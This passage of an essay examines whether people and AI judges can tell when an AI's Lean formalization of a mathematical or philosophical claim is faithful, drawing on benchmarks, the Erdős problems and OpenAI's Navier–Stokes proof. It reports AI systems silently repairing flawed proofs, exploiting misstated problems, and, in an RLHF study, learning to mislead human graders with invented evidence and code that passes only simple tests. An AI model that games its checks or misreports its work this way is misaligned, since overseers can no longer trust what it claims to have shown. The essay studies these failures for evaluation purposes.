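Order effects are at least easy to detect by showing different readers the cases in different orders. If their verdicts on a definition depend on the order, nobody should rely on those verdicts.

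### What philosophers do agree on

Philosophers agree much more about small questions than about large ones. Chalmers asked philosophers on the internet for arguments that nearly everyone in the profession thinks succeed. They suggested many, including Russell's refutation of Frege's Basic Law V. Most were arguments against fairly specific views. Chalmers thinks philosophers also often converge on conditional claims about what you have to accept if you accept something else.

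This is encouraging, because finding a case where a definition fails is a small negative result of this kind. It suggests that philosophers will often agree to reject a bad definition once somebody has found the flaw. It gives less reason to expect agreement on accepting a good one, since that requires confidence that no flaw remains.

Philosophers don't fully agree even about failures. Chalmers's example of a settled small question is whether knowledge is justified true belief. Most philosophers think Gettier showed that it isn't, but in the 2020 survey, 24% of the roughly 1,000 who answered a question about this accepted or leaned toward the view that it is. Some of them may use "justified" so strictly that Smith's belief about the ten coins isn't justified. They might then agree with everyone else about whether Smith has knowledge and still disagree about whether a formal definition is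 faithful.

Philosophers also disagree about logic. In the survey, 54% favored classical logic and 26% favored a non-classical one. This disagreement matters less than it may seem, because someone who rejects a classical rule can still agree about what follows from it, and a proof assistant can check what follows anyway.

Another reply to the skeptic is that people can disagree about an answer even when both have checked the argument carefully. One argument against free will has two premises: if earlier events determine everything we do, then nobody could ever have acted differently, and nobody who couldn't have acted differently is free. It concludes that if earlier events determine everything we do, nobody is free. Many people who believe in free will accept that the conclusion follows but reject one of the premises. They and their opponents could still agree that a formal version of the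 argument is faithful, because their disagreement is about whether the premises are true.

I think this reply works when the formal statement leaves the disputed premise as an assumption, as the theorems about populations did, but not when the AI writes the premise into a definition. If the AI defines "free" as "able to have acted differently", people who reject the premise will reject the definition too, and the disagreement about starting points becomes a disagreement about faithfulness.

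Small results would also help more if philosophers built on them. According to *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), philosophers divide their subject into small questions, as scientists do, but are very reluctant to take one another's findings for granted. Mathematicians can use a definition from Lean's library that other people have already examined. If every philosopher insists on judging each definition personally, they can't build on one another's judgments of faithfulness.

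### Does anyone need a theory of good philosophy?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, thinks philosophy has a more basic problem than disagreement, which is that it lacks even a rough formal account of good reasoning. Mathematics has one in logic and set theory, and science has one in Solomonoff induction, which makes predictions by considering every explanation that a computer could run and giving more weight to the shorter ones. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Wei Dai reports making little progress alone on understanding how philosophy works, and finding almost nobody else who is trying. If nobody knows what makes philosophical reasoning correct, it is hard to see how anyone could certify that an AI's is, including its reasoning about whether its own definitions are faithful.

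Timothy Williamson, who defends building models in philosophy, thinks philosophy is a science, though like mathematics it isn't a natural science. He thinks it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. When someone proposes a deep difference, Williamson usually argues that it is trivial or that it misdescribes philosophy or the other sciences. If he is right, AI systems that can take over research in the other sciences should be able to take over philosophy too.

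It isn't clear that this follows. Whether an AI would find out when it was wrong matters more than whether we call philosophy a science. An AI that rejected quantum mechanics would make bad predictions, and one that thought 2 + 2 = 5 would soon run into problems, but one with a false theory of free will might never notice its mistake.

But Wei Dai's standard also seems too high. Mathematicians judged proofs quite reliably for two thousand years before Frege gave them a modern logic. They had good reason to trust their judgment without a theory of it, partly because people who checked the same proof separately usually agreed. So we could trust judgments of faithfulness without a theory of philosophy if they had a good record, but we would need a way to establish that record.

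Bentham's Bulldog describes a proposal by Carl Shulman for choosing which AIs to ask about philosophy. Developers would train several AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions, and pick those that did best on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting. Developers could test AI judges of faithfulness similarly, on translations whose errors have since been discovered. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges the risk that the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about philosophical ones. Careful reasoning can also make a set of beliefs more consistent without correcting the mistaken assumptions it started from.

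Forethought also published a conversation between Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, and Fin Moorhouse about whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy. Moorhouse doubted that having AIs evaluate their own successors would work well enough. They also discussed how rejecting moral conclusions that seem weird to humans could lock in something mediocre.

The four-step plan requires less of people than this, because they only have to recognize their own question, not brilliant philosophy. This advantage disappears if the AI's best definition of "free" runs to hundreds of lines or uses concepts that no human has thought of. Readers may also reject a faithful statement because they know that the AI has proved something weird.

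### If there is no fact to get right

Some of the large questions may have no true answers, though the skeptic has so far assumed that they do and that philosophers keep missing them. The PhilPapers survey let respondents say that there was "no fact of the matter", and Chalmers is sympathetic to this view about ethics and about some questions about what exists.

Suppose there is no fact about whether you would survive if a machine destroyed your body and built a copy. An AI could prove that you survive by defining survival as the continuation of your memories and character, or prove that you don't by defining it as requiring the same living body. Neither statement can be faithful or unfaithful to the true answer, because there isn't one. Accepting either one means choosing what to count as survival, and that choice can be sensible or foolish depending on what you want the concept for. But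 it would be a mistake to treat the proof as a discovery that people survive.

The skeptical argument doesn't apply to a question with no right answer, because philosophers' disagreement about it isn't evidence that their judgment is bad.

A question can also lack an answer in some cases but not in others. Under both definitions, you survive a night's sleep. An AI could therefore prove what follows from each definition that people find acceptable, and report an answer only where all the definitions give the same one. People would still have to decide which definitions are acceptable, but they wouldn't have to choose one of them.

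A commenter on Wei Dai's post raised the same possibility about philosophical method, suggesting that there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. Another replied that people would then need to decide which ways they endorse before handing the work to something smarter than they are, since an AI can't discover a right way if none exists.

Sometimes people appear to disagree only because they use a word differently. Chalmers thinks this is common in debates about free will. In that case, two formal statements could each be faithful to a different person's question, and the plan would work well for both people. He also thinks a real disagreement often remains once everyone has explained what they mean.

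Philosophers disagree about which questions have answers. In the survey, 62% thought there are moral facts of some kind and 26% thought there aren't. So a judge may not know whether accepting a definition of "good" would be a discovery or a choice.

### Do the two kinds of error share a cause?

For questions that have answers, the skeptic's argument requires errors about faithfulness to have the same source as errors about answers, and even that may not be enough. Suppose 60 of 100 philosophers have the right answer to some question. Each of the 100 then chooses between a faithful formal statement and an unfaithful one, which lead to opposite answers.

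| How they pick | Right, of the 60 who were right before | Right, of the 40 who were wrong before | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own answer makes no difference | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Their own answer makes some difference | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| They always pick the statement that supports their answer | 60 | 0 | 60 |

In the middle row, all the mistakes come from people who were already wrong, so the two kinds of error are connected, but the plan still helps. It is useless only in the last row, where nobody picks a statement that goes against their own view.

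There is some evidence that philosophers' judgments of faithfulness are connected to their answers. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) found that extraversion, a partly heritable personality trait, influenced judgments about freedom even among people who scored well on a test of expertise in the free will debate. If temperament affects whether an action seems free, it will probably also affect whether a definition of "free" seems right. Byrd reports that philosophers who make certain systematic reasoning errors tend toward certain philosophical views.

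Other evidence suggests that the skills are partly separate. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which philosophers did unusually well on simple math problems with a tempting wrong answer, and another in which philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers at evaluating arguments. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* describes research that is closer to the task of reading a definition. Philosophers were better than psychology undergraduates at ignoring things a word usually suggests but doesn't imply in context. But they were just as prone to a related bias, in which the usual meaning of a word distorts how people understand a sentence.

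None of this measures how the same people do at both tasks, but an experiment could. Researchers would ask philosophers for their answers to several questions. Some weeks later, they would show the same philosophers formal statements, some with a planted flaw such as a missing condition. Only half the philosophers would learn what the AI had proved from each statement. The researchers would then compare how often philosophers accepted flawed statements that supported their own answers with how often they accepted flawed statements that opposed them.

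If the two rates were about the same, the skeptical argument would fail for flaws of this kind, however much philosophers disagreed about the answers. Suppose instead that people accepted 60% of the flawed statements that supported their views and 10% of the others. If the gap closed when they didn't know what the AI had proved, hiding the result until they had judged the statement would be enough to prevent the bias. If the gap remained, the skeptic would have a much better case, because people's views would be affecting how they read the definitions.

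The experiment would work only for flaws that the researchers could recognize. They could deliberately leave a condition out of a definition of knowledge, but they couldn't grade anyone's choice between the two definitions of "rational" in Newcomb's problem without first deciding whether to take one box or both.

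## How accurately do people and machines judge faithfulness in mathematics?

Most measurements of how accurately people and machines judge faithfulness come from mathematics, where experts can usually tell whether a translation is right. In 2026 several groups had AI systems translate theorems and definitions from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, then compared AI judges' verdicts on the translations with those of human experts.

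### Undergraduate theorems

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) used 227 statements from four university textbooks. There were no official translations to compare with, and a theorem can have several faithful ones, so the researchers accepted a translation if it compiled, meaning it was well formed in Lean, and if two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

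To test this rule, three people independently reviewed 59 translations by a system called Aristotle. The rule agreed with the majority on 54 of them, or 92%. Pairs of reviewers agreed with each other on 76% to 91% of the translations. When two reviewers agreed, the rule matched their verdict about as often as the third reviewer did. The reviewers split two to one against one translation because it didn't separately state part of the theorem that Lean's types already guaranteed.

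We can estimate the false acceptance rate from another test, on translations by an AI agent that Zhang and colleagues built. Of the 198 translations that compiled, the rule accepted 131 and rejected 67. Reviewers found that 54 of the rejected ones were unfaithful and 13 were faithful. An expert checked 70 of the accepted ones and found 3 unfaithful, which suggests about 6 among all 131. So the rule accepted roughly 6 of 60 unfaithful translations and rejected 13 of 138 faithful ones, and both error rates are about 9%. Since the expert checked only a sample, the false acceptance rate could plausibly be from 4% to 22%. The estimate is still close to the 10% of unfaithful formalizations that the careful judge accepted in the first section's arithmetic.

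Newer models translate much better. As a judge, GPT-5.2 accepted its own single-attempt translations for 21% of the statements, and translations by GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 for 83%. An AI review found that only 4 of GPT-5.2's 54 rejections of the newer models' work were real translation errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it was partly reviewing its own translations. But Lean proofs also showed that nine pairs of translations with different grades were equivalent, which suggests that the grades were often at fault. When nearly all translations are faithful, most of a judge's rejections can be mistaken even if the judge rarely makes a mistake.

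A wrong rejection can do more harm than the delay the first section focused on, because an AI that revises whatever the judge rejects may ruin a formalization that was already right. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, analyze a system that revises a formalization up to five times to satisfy eight automatic checks. They prove that a correct first draft can end up incorrect only if some check wrongly rejects it. They also give an upper limit on the harm from adding a check when the sequence of drafts stays the same. If the system was returning correct formalizations for 60 of 100 problems, and the new check wrongly rejects a tenth of those, at most 6 more problems can end with a wrong formalization that passes every check.

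In their experiments, an AI judge sometimes detected that a revision had changed the meaning, but the system kept the revision because it brought the formalization closer to passing the proof assistant's checks. The overall faithfulness scores are less reliable because the same AI model wrote and scored the formalizations.

### Graduate textbooks and missing context

Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *MathAtlas*, collected about 52,000 definitions, theorems, proofs and exercises from 103 graduate textbooks. They selected AI translations of 200 of these so that faithful and unfaithful ones were more evenly balanced, labeled them, and tested AI judges on them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, correctly judged 86% of the definitions and 80% of the theorems and other statements. CriticLean, a judge trained specifically for this task, scored 86% on an older benchmark but only 75% on these statements.

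Judges did no worse on definitions, which is mildly encouraging because philosophical formalizations depend heavily on them. But these definitions came from textbooks, so the judges could compare each translation with an exact original.

Results for whole books can be much worse than these scores suggest. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes a Lean user who examined a book in which Meta counted 56% of the statements as formalized. He couldn't find one formalized statement without a fatal error.

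Faithfulness is hard to judge partly because a sentence in a textbook can depend on earlier pages. In Sheldon Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right*, the letter F means either the real or the complex numbers. An expert-curated benchmark included a formal version of one of Axler's exercises that covered only the complex numbers, a mistake that nobody could have found by reading the exercise alone. Other experts later corrected it.

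*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 460 translations, together with the text and definitions they depended on. Four experts marked which phrases corresponded to which pieces of Lean, and where the two didn't match. A second expert then reviewed each item. The final marks overlapped with the original ones by 82%, but this doesn't measure independent agreement, because the second expert could see the first one's marks.

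GPT-6 Astra's overall verdicts were 93% accurate, based on the average of its accuracy on faithful items and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. But it found every fault in only 34% of the faulty items, and in under 5% of those with two or more faults. A judge can correctly reject a formalization after finding one fault, but repairing it requires finding them all.

For some items, Feng and colleagues also wrote one context that made the translation faithful and another that made it unfaithful. With the context included, GPT-6 Astra was right 97% of the time when the translation was faithful and every time when it was unfaithful. When the context was removed, so that nobody could tell whether the translation was faithful, the model recognized this only 28% of the time and otherwise gave a definite verdict.

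### Testing a statement by its implications

In June 2026 Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, proposed testing a formal statement by what it implies and what implies it. One of their examples is the theorem that every continuous function on a nonempty compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, reaches a maximum somewhere in the set. If the function is *f* and the set is *K*, a faithful version ends like this:

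`∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`

There is a point *x* where the function is at least as large as at every point *y*. Swapping the quantifiers, "there is" and "for every", gives:

`∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`

This requires only that for each point there is some point where the function is at least as large, which is trivially true because we can choose the same point. The same mistake is to confuse "every action aims at some good" with "there is one good at which every action aims."

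The method works in four steps:

1. An AI reads the original theorem and writes test statements, such as some that should follow from it and some that shouldn't. For the theorem about maximums, one consequence is that the function never exceeds some fixed number.
2. An AI translates the test statements into Lean.
3. Lean's automatic tools spend up to 30 seconds on each possible implication between the formal statement and a test statement.
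4. A program compares the results with what the original theorem should imply, and accepts the formal statement, rejects it or sends it to a person.

Mohammad and Sheikh tested this method on 2,183 pairs of theorems and formal statements, many of which they had altered by fixed rules. The method caught 89.6% of the altered statements and wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful ones. An AI judge that also wrongly flagged 3% caught only 63.3% of the altered statements. The method caught 94% of swapped quantifiers, its best result, and 66% of changes to an object's type, its worst.

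Altered statements may be easier to catch than real mistakes, so the researchers also used 384 translations by an AI. They measured agreement using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.81 between two experts, 0.77 between the method and the experts, and 0.58 between the AI judge and the experts.

These are good results, but using implications to compare true theorems has a logical problem. If Lean can prove a test statement from its library, it can also prove that *any* formal statement implies it. Both versions of the theorem about maximums are true and provable, so each implies the other in this sense. Mohammad and Sheikh's definition of faithfulness counts the swapped version as faithful, because it requires only that Lean's library can prove the formal statement is equivalent to versions mathematicians would accept. The test can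 tell the two apart only if its tools are too weak to prove the test statements from scratch, so better tools might make the test worse.

The method also misses differences that Mohammad and Sheikh describe as matters of convention. Their example is a theorem about groups, where every operation can be undone. If a structure-preserving map between groups sends only the neutral element to the neutral element, then it never sends two different elements to the same element. The AI stated this for monoids, where operations needn't be reversible, and the method accepted the translation.

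But the version for monoids is false, so this is more than a difference in convention. The map that sends each pair of non-negative whole numbers to its sum is a counterexample. It sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 2) and (2, 1) to 3.

### Silent repair

An AI's translation may also make an argument look better than it is. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by altering correct steps from mathematical solutions so that they no longer followed. If Lean could prove the translation of an altered step, the AI had very probably corrected the mistake without reporting it.

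In one example, they changed a 45 to a 51 in a step that assumed 3ˣ = 5. An AI called Kimina treated *x* as a real number when it translated the correct step, but as a whole number when it translated the incorrect one. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so any conclusion followed from the assumption.

Cornish and colleagues tested eight systems. The four trained specifically for formalization all often repaired mistakes silently, and the ones that were best at translating correct steps did this most. The other four, general-purpose models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, did it significantly less.

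An AI told to preserve a proof's meaning may still correct its mistakes. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that formalizes students' proofs and was instructed to preserve their meaning. Experts found that it had unfaithfully handled 22 of 117 incorrect steps, but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. A common cause was a small slip, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't match, which the AI fixed because Lean wouldn't compile the step otherwise.

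Recent general-purpose models do this too. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong, as setting *x* to 0 shows. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a correct proof with the right factors.

In philosophy, a repair like this could hide a missing premise. Suppose someone argues that if earlier events determine everything we do, nobody could have acted differently, and so nobody is free. This follows only if being free requires having been able to act differently, and many people believe in free will but deny that premise. If an AI adds the premise without mentioning it, Lean will accept the proof and a reader may think the original argument was valid.

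### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a fluid starting at rest, with a smooth outside force acting on it, can develop a singularity in finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof.

In October Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that they didn't match in at least two places:

- One estimate in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a solution by using *m* + 4 derivatives of the function it starts from. The corresponding Lean result needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker.
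- Another estimate bounds an effect of the pressure by using a measure of the fluid's velocity. The Lean version also depends on how quickly the velocity changes from place to place, and has a different proof.

The researchers found it delicate and very time-consuming to check the details by hand. When they told GPT-6 Astra which estimates to compare, it described each mismatch in about three minutes.

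Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they conclude that the Lean proof gives no assurance that the paper's argument is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a different solution from the paper's, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes this as a dispute about whether the formal *statement* is faithful, but Bastounis and colleagues question only whether the proofs match.

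A separate question is whether a blow-up with an outside force answers what mathematicians were asking. OpenAI's theorem does answer the official question, because the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for resolving any of four statements, and statement C allows such a force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, told Quanta Magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

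But Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been thinking about a fluid with no outside force. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician in Chicago, told Howlett that the Clay problem was settled but the main problem wasn't. Three other mathematicians had just proved that OpenAI's blow-up disappears without the force. Diego Córdoba, whose work OpenAI's proof built on, answered that including a force makes sense because every known fluid is subject to one.

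Comparing the Lean statement with statement C wouldn't have revealed this difference, because the difference is between the official wording and what most experts cared about. That wording had been public for 26 years. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a proof that a blow-up can happen without a force. But when Liu described it that month, they hadn't released the numerical part and nobody had independently checked the proof.

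### Is resolving ambiguity harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI can always resolve ambiguities in mathematical text correctly, even with a device that solves the halting problem.

In their example, a textbook author describes a program that lists polynomials. The author picks one of them, *p*, lets *n* be the smallest whole number for which *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has no solution in whole numbers, sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1), and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

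The algebra is trivial, but there may be no such *n*. For example, the equation *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n* = 0 has a solution for every *n*, namely *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0. Then *r* doesn't refer to anything, and Bastounis and colleagues think a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark. Lean may accept it anyway, because its standard operation for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 for an empty set. We saw a similar fault in the Prover9 version of Anselm's argument, which assumed that "the greatest conceivable thing" refers to something.

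A translator that never made this mistake would have to determine, for every polynomial on the list, whether *n* exists. With a device that solved the halting problem, it could check any particular number by finding out whether a search for a solution would ever stop. But if no number works, the translator might go on trying numbers forever. Bastounis and colleagues show that no program can avoid this in general, and that there is no upper limit to how hard other examples can be.

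However, this worst-case result shows only that every translator will fail on some polynomials, not how often such failures happen in ordinary mathematics. Similarly, no program can correctly determine for every program whether it halts, but programmers can usually tell whether their own programs do. People face the same limit as AI systems, so the theorem doesn't show that human translators are better.

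A translator can also often avoid the problem by stating the assumption explicitly, as in "*if* there is such an *n*, then the equation about *r* holds." This differs slightly from what the author wrote, but it wouldn't mislead anyone. The measured error rates are much better evidence about typical cases than the theorem is.

### From theorems to contested concepts

All of these measurements depend on experts agreeing about what counts as faithful. Mohammad and Sheikh define a faithful formal statement as one that competent mathematicians would accept, and the other studies mostly compare AI judges with expert labels.

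Suppose an AI defines "free" so that an action can be free even if earlier events determined it, and 59% of philosophers accept this definition, the same share that held the corresponding view in the PhilPapers survey. Two philosophers picked at random would agree about the definition only 52% of the time, compared with 76% to 91% for the reviewers of mathematical translations. Researchers could still measure how well an AI judge matched the majority vote, but this would measure how well the judge predicts philosophers' opinions.

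Testing a definition by its implications runs into the same disagreement. An obvious test for "free" is whether the definition implies that nobody acts freely if earlier events determine everything they do. Some philosophers think a correct definition must imply this, and others think it must not. They agree about easier tests, such as whether it implies that someone blown over by the wind doesn't fall freely, but definitions from both sides pass those. The logical problem with comparing true theorems would be less serious here, because no library already contains proofs about which actions are free.

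The results probably carry over to philosophy best for flaws that have little to do with the disputed concept, such as swapped quantifiers, impossible assumptions and silently added premises. Even these may be harder to avoid in philosophy, where an AI would often have to write its own axioms instead of relying on a library. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, think the gap between valid proofs and faithful translations is especially serious in that situation.

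Missing context may be a bigger problem. GPT-6 Astra usually failed to notice when a mathematical statement could be read in two ways, though it judged both readings well once someone supplied the missing text. A reader of Axler's exercise can turn back to the page that explains what F means. But when someone asks whether it is rational to take both of Newcomb's boxes, there may be no text that explains what they mean by "rational".

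## What changes when an AI is rewarded for formalizations that people accept?

The error rates from mathematics mostly measure how often judges err on translations by AIs that were trying to translate well. If developers reward an AI whenever a person accepts its formalization, these rates will be too low, because the unfaithful formalizations that reach people will be the kind that judges tend to miss.

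### Fifty tries against a careful judge

Suppose a judge accepts only 5% of unfaithful formalizations, and an AI earns a reward for any accepted proof that people have free will. The AI can't prove this from a faithful definition, so it writes 50 unfaithful definitions that imply people have free will and submits them one at a time. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

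Searching like this can make most of the accepted formalizations unfaithful, even if the judge is no less careful. Suppose the AI's first proposal is faithful for 30 of 100 questions, and the judge accepts 24 of those 30 and 5% of the other 70. If the AI gets one proposal per question, 87% of the accepted formalizations are faithful. If it instead answers each rejection with more unfaithful statements, until the judge accepts one or has seen 50 for that question, the judge accepts the same 24 faithful statements and about 70 unfaithful ones. Only about a quarter of the accepted formalizations are then faithful.

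Rejecting a faithful formalization also does harm, because the AI then tries unfaithful ones, and the judge will probably accept one of them.

The 92% figure assumes the judge's errors are independent. If all 50 definitions have the same flaw, a judge who notices it once will probably notice it every time, and the AI's chance of getting an unfaithful definition accepted stays near 5%. If the AI tries many different flaws, its chance gets closer to 92%. Training can raise the chance further, because an AI that has found a flaw the judge misses can use it again on the next question. To keep the chance at 5% over 50 independent tries, the judge could accept only about one in a thousand unfaithful formalizations.

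The AI needn't intend to deceive anyone, because a program that wrote definitions at random and kept the ones people accepted would have the same effect.

### Erdős problems that were too easy

Mathematicians have already seen a similar selection effect with AIs that were not rewarded for persuading people. The AIs tried many open problems, and the ones they solved were often those that someone had misstated or misread.

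Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Some are ambiguous as Erdős wrote them, and Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave several of the open problems to Aristotle, an AI made by Harmonic. Aristotle proved problem 124 in Lean overnight.

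Take the powers of 3, 4 and 7, counting 1 as a power of each: 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on. The problem is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of some of these, with each entry used at most once. Erdős posed it for any list of different bases *d*, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

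In this version the answer is yes, and the proof is short:

1. Let *x* be any power on the list. For each base *d*, the powers of *d* below *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1).
2. Adding this up over all the bases gives at least *x* − 1, because the fractions add up to at least 1.
3. So each number on the list is at most one more than the sum of the numbers before it. A list that starts with 1 and has this property can make every positive whole number.

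Erdős and three colleagues had asked a harder question in 1996. Their sums can't use 1, and the bases must have no common factor. Without the second condition, the bases could all be even, and then no sum would be odd. Two 1997 collections of Erdős's problems leave that condition out, and if we allow 1, the problem becomes the easy one above.

Experts caught this within hours. Nguyễn's thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) announced the proof on the Lean community's chat forum. About forty minutes later, Kevin Buzzard noticed how short the proof was and asked for someone who knew Erdős's problems to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". About two hours after that, Bloom explained that there were two versions of the problem and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. He wasn't certain which one Erdős had meant in 1997. Erdős may have miswritten the hard problem, or he may have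 overlooked the easy argument, which the 1996 paper doesn't mention either.

Aristotle has exploited simpler mistakes too. *Formalization of Erdős problems*, Alexeev's December 2025 post on the Xena Project blog, describes a Lean version of problem 480 that required *m* to be nonzero instead of *n*. Aristotle found a counterexample that depended on this error. Fan Chung and Ron Graham had already solved the real problem, so the counterexample suggested that the Lean statement was wrong. Alexeev found such errors more often than he had expected.

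Problem 728 was too vague to solve until people agreed on a reading. It asks how large *a* + *b* − *n* can be if *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!. Taken literally, this is trivial, because if *a* = *n* the two products are equal and *b* can be as large as we like. Erdős presumably meant to exclude such cases, for example by keeping *a* and *b* well below *n*. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), Kevin Barreto announced an AI proof of one version on 4 January 2026. People on Bloom's site discussed what Erdős had wanted and decided the proof was only a partial result. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to the version they had settled on, and Aristotle produced a Lean proof by 6 January. The mathematician Terence Tao described the problem as solved in the spirit the site's community had reconstructed.

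### How often AIs answered the wrong question

A larger test came from Google DeepMind, which ran an AI called Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open in December 2025. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what mathematicians made of the 200 answers they could definitely mark right or wrong:

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
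| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but not about the intended problem | 50 |
| Correct and about the intended problem | 13 |

So 79% of the 63 correct answers addressed the wrong question. Usually Aletheia had chosen a different valid meaning for a technical term, because nobody had given it the definitions that Bloom's site uses. Sometimes the website or Erdős himself had made a mistake. Many of the unintended versions were trivial, which was a useful warning, but the version of problem 75 that Aletheia solved was substantial. The site had copied it accurately from one of Erdős's papers, and only outside experts realized that Erdős had stated it wrongly there.

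Selection can produce figures like these even if few problems have a faulty reading. Suppose 35 of the 700 problems have an easy, unintended reading, and the AI solves all of those but only 2% of the rest. About 73% of its solutions will then be to the wrong question, even though 95% of the problems had no faulty reading.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) claims that a complete Lean proof closes the gap between the 200 answers and the 13 good ones. Feng and colleagues say that formal verification can't help with misread problems, and they seem to be right. Lean could have eliminated the 137 flawed answers, but the share of correct answers to the intended problem would have risen only from 6.5% to 21%. Barreto, who worked on the study, says in Asher's thread *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (2026) that he pushed for using AI to translate the answers into Lean. The team turned this down because of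 the effort needed to check the statements. This is some evidence that checking a statement isn't always much less work than checking a proof.

Similar trouble arose when the problems were already in Lean. DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus settled nine of 353 formal statements about Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that these nine belonged to seven problems, and that only four of the seven were clear successes. One of the other three depends on the word "density", which has several meanings in number theory. AlphaProof Nexus disproved the claim for one meaning and proved it for another, but the claim remains open for a third.

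### Fixing the statement before the search

Mathematicians now often don't let the AI choose the formal statement. When Aristotle formalized a solution to problem 367, Alexeev wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits", as quoted in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.

FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, does this more systematically. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures. Fifty of the Lean statements came from DeepMind's Formal Conjectures library. An AI translated the other 18, and Bloom checked each against the original problem. Where a problem had several readings, he chose the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. An AI must then prove or disprove exactly that statement. A program called Comparator rejects the proof if the AI has altered the statement or any definition it relies on, or has added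 an axiom. By 29 October 2026, people and AIs had solved 17 of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

This prevents an AI from choosing among statements, but any mistake that Bloom missed is still likely to turn up among the solved problems. The maintainers of DeepMind's library therefore inspect every proof of an open conjecture by hand. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), they also use the AI's ability to find easy versions by regularly running provers on the whole library. The results mostly reveal errors in the statements, and contributors have fixed 291 so far.

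### Training on approval

The AIs that worked on Erdős's problems had to satisfy Lean or a team of graders, but nobody had trained them to win the graders' approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of such training. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that rewards a model for outputs people are likely to approve of. People then judged answers from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long text and ten minutes to judge a computer program.

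Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers became hardly any more accurate. In one version of the question task, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after. For programs, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 18 points. The models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to make consistent arguments with subtle fallacies.

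The programming result is closest to the case of definitions. The researchers had noticed that people usually tested a program on two or three simple inputs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. It learned to write programs that passed the tests people thought of but failed on other inputs. An AI rewarded when readers accept its definition of "free" could likewise learn to write one that gets familiar cases right, such as the person blown over by the wind, and fails only in cases readers don't check.

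A method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity did no better than chance on these models. It had been almost perfect at spotting models that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

The experiment used small models and hurried judges, and someone with a whole day to study one line of Lean should do better. But today's models are far better at arguing. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Tao said that AIs are much better at sounding right than at being right, and that they "cheat like crazy" to reach a goal. He thinks making them write proofs in a formal language would mostly solve this problem for proofs. The problem would remain for definitions, because people still have to judge those.

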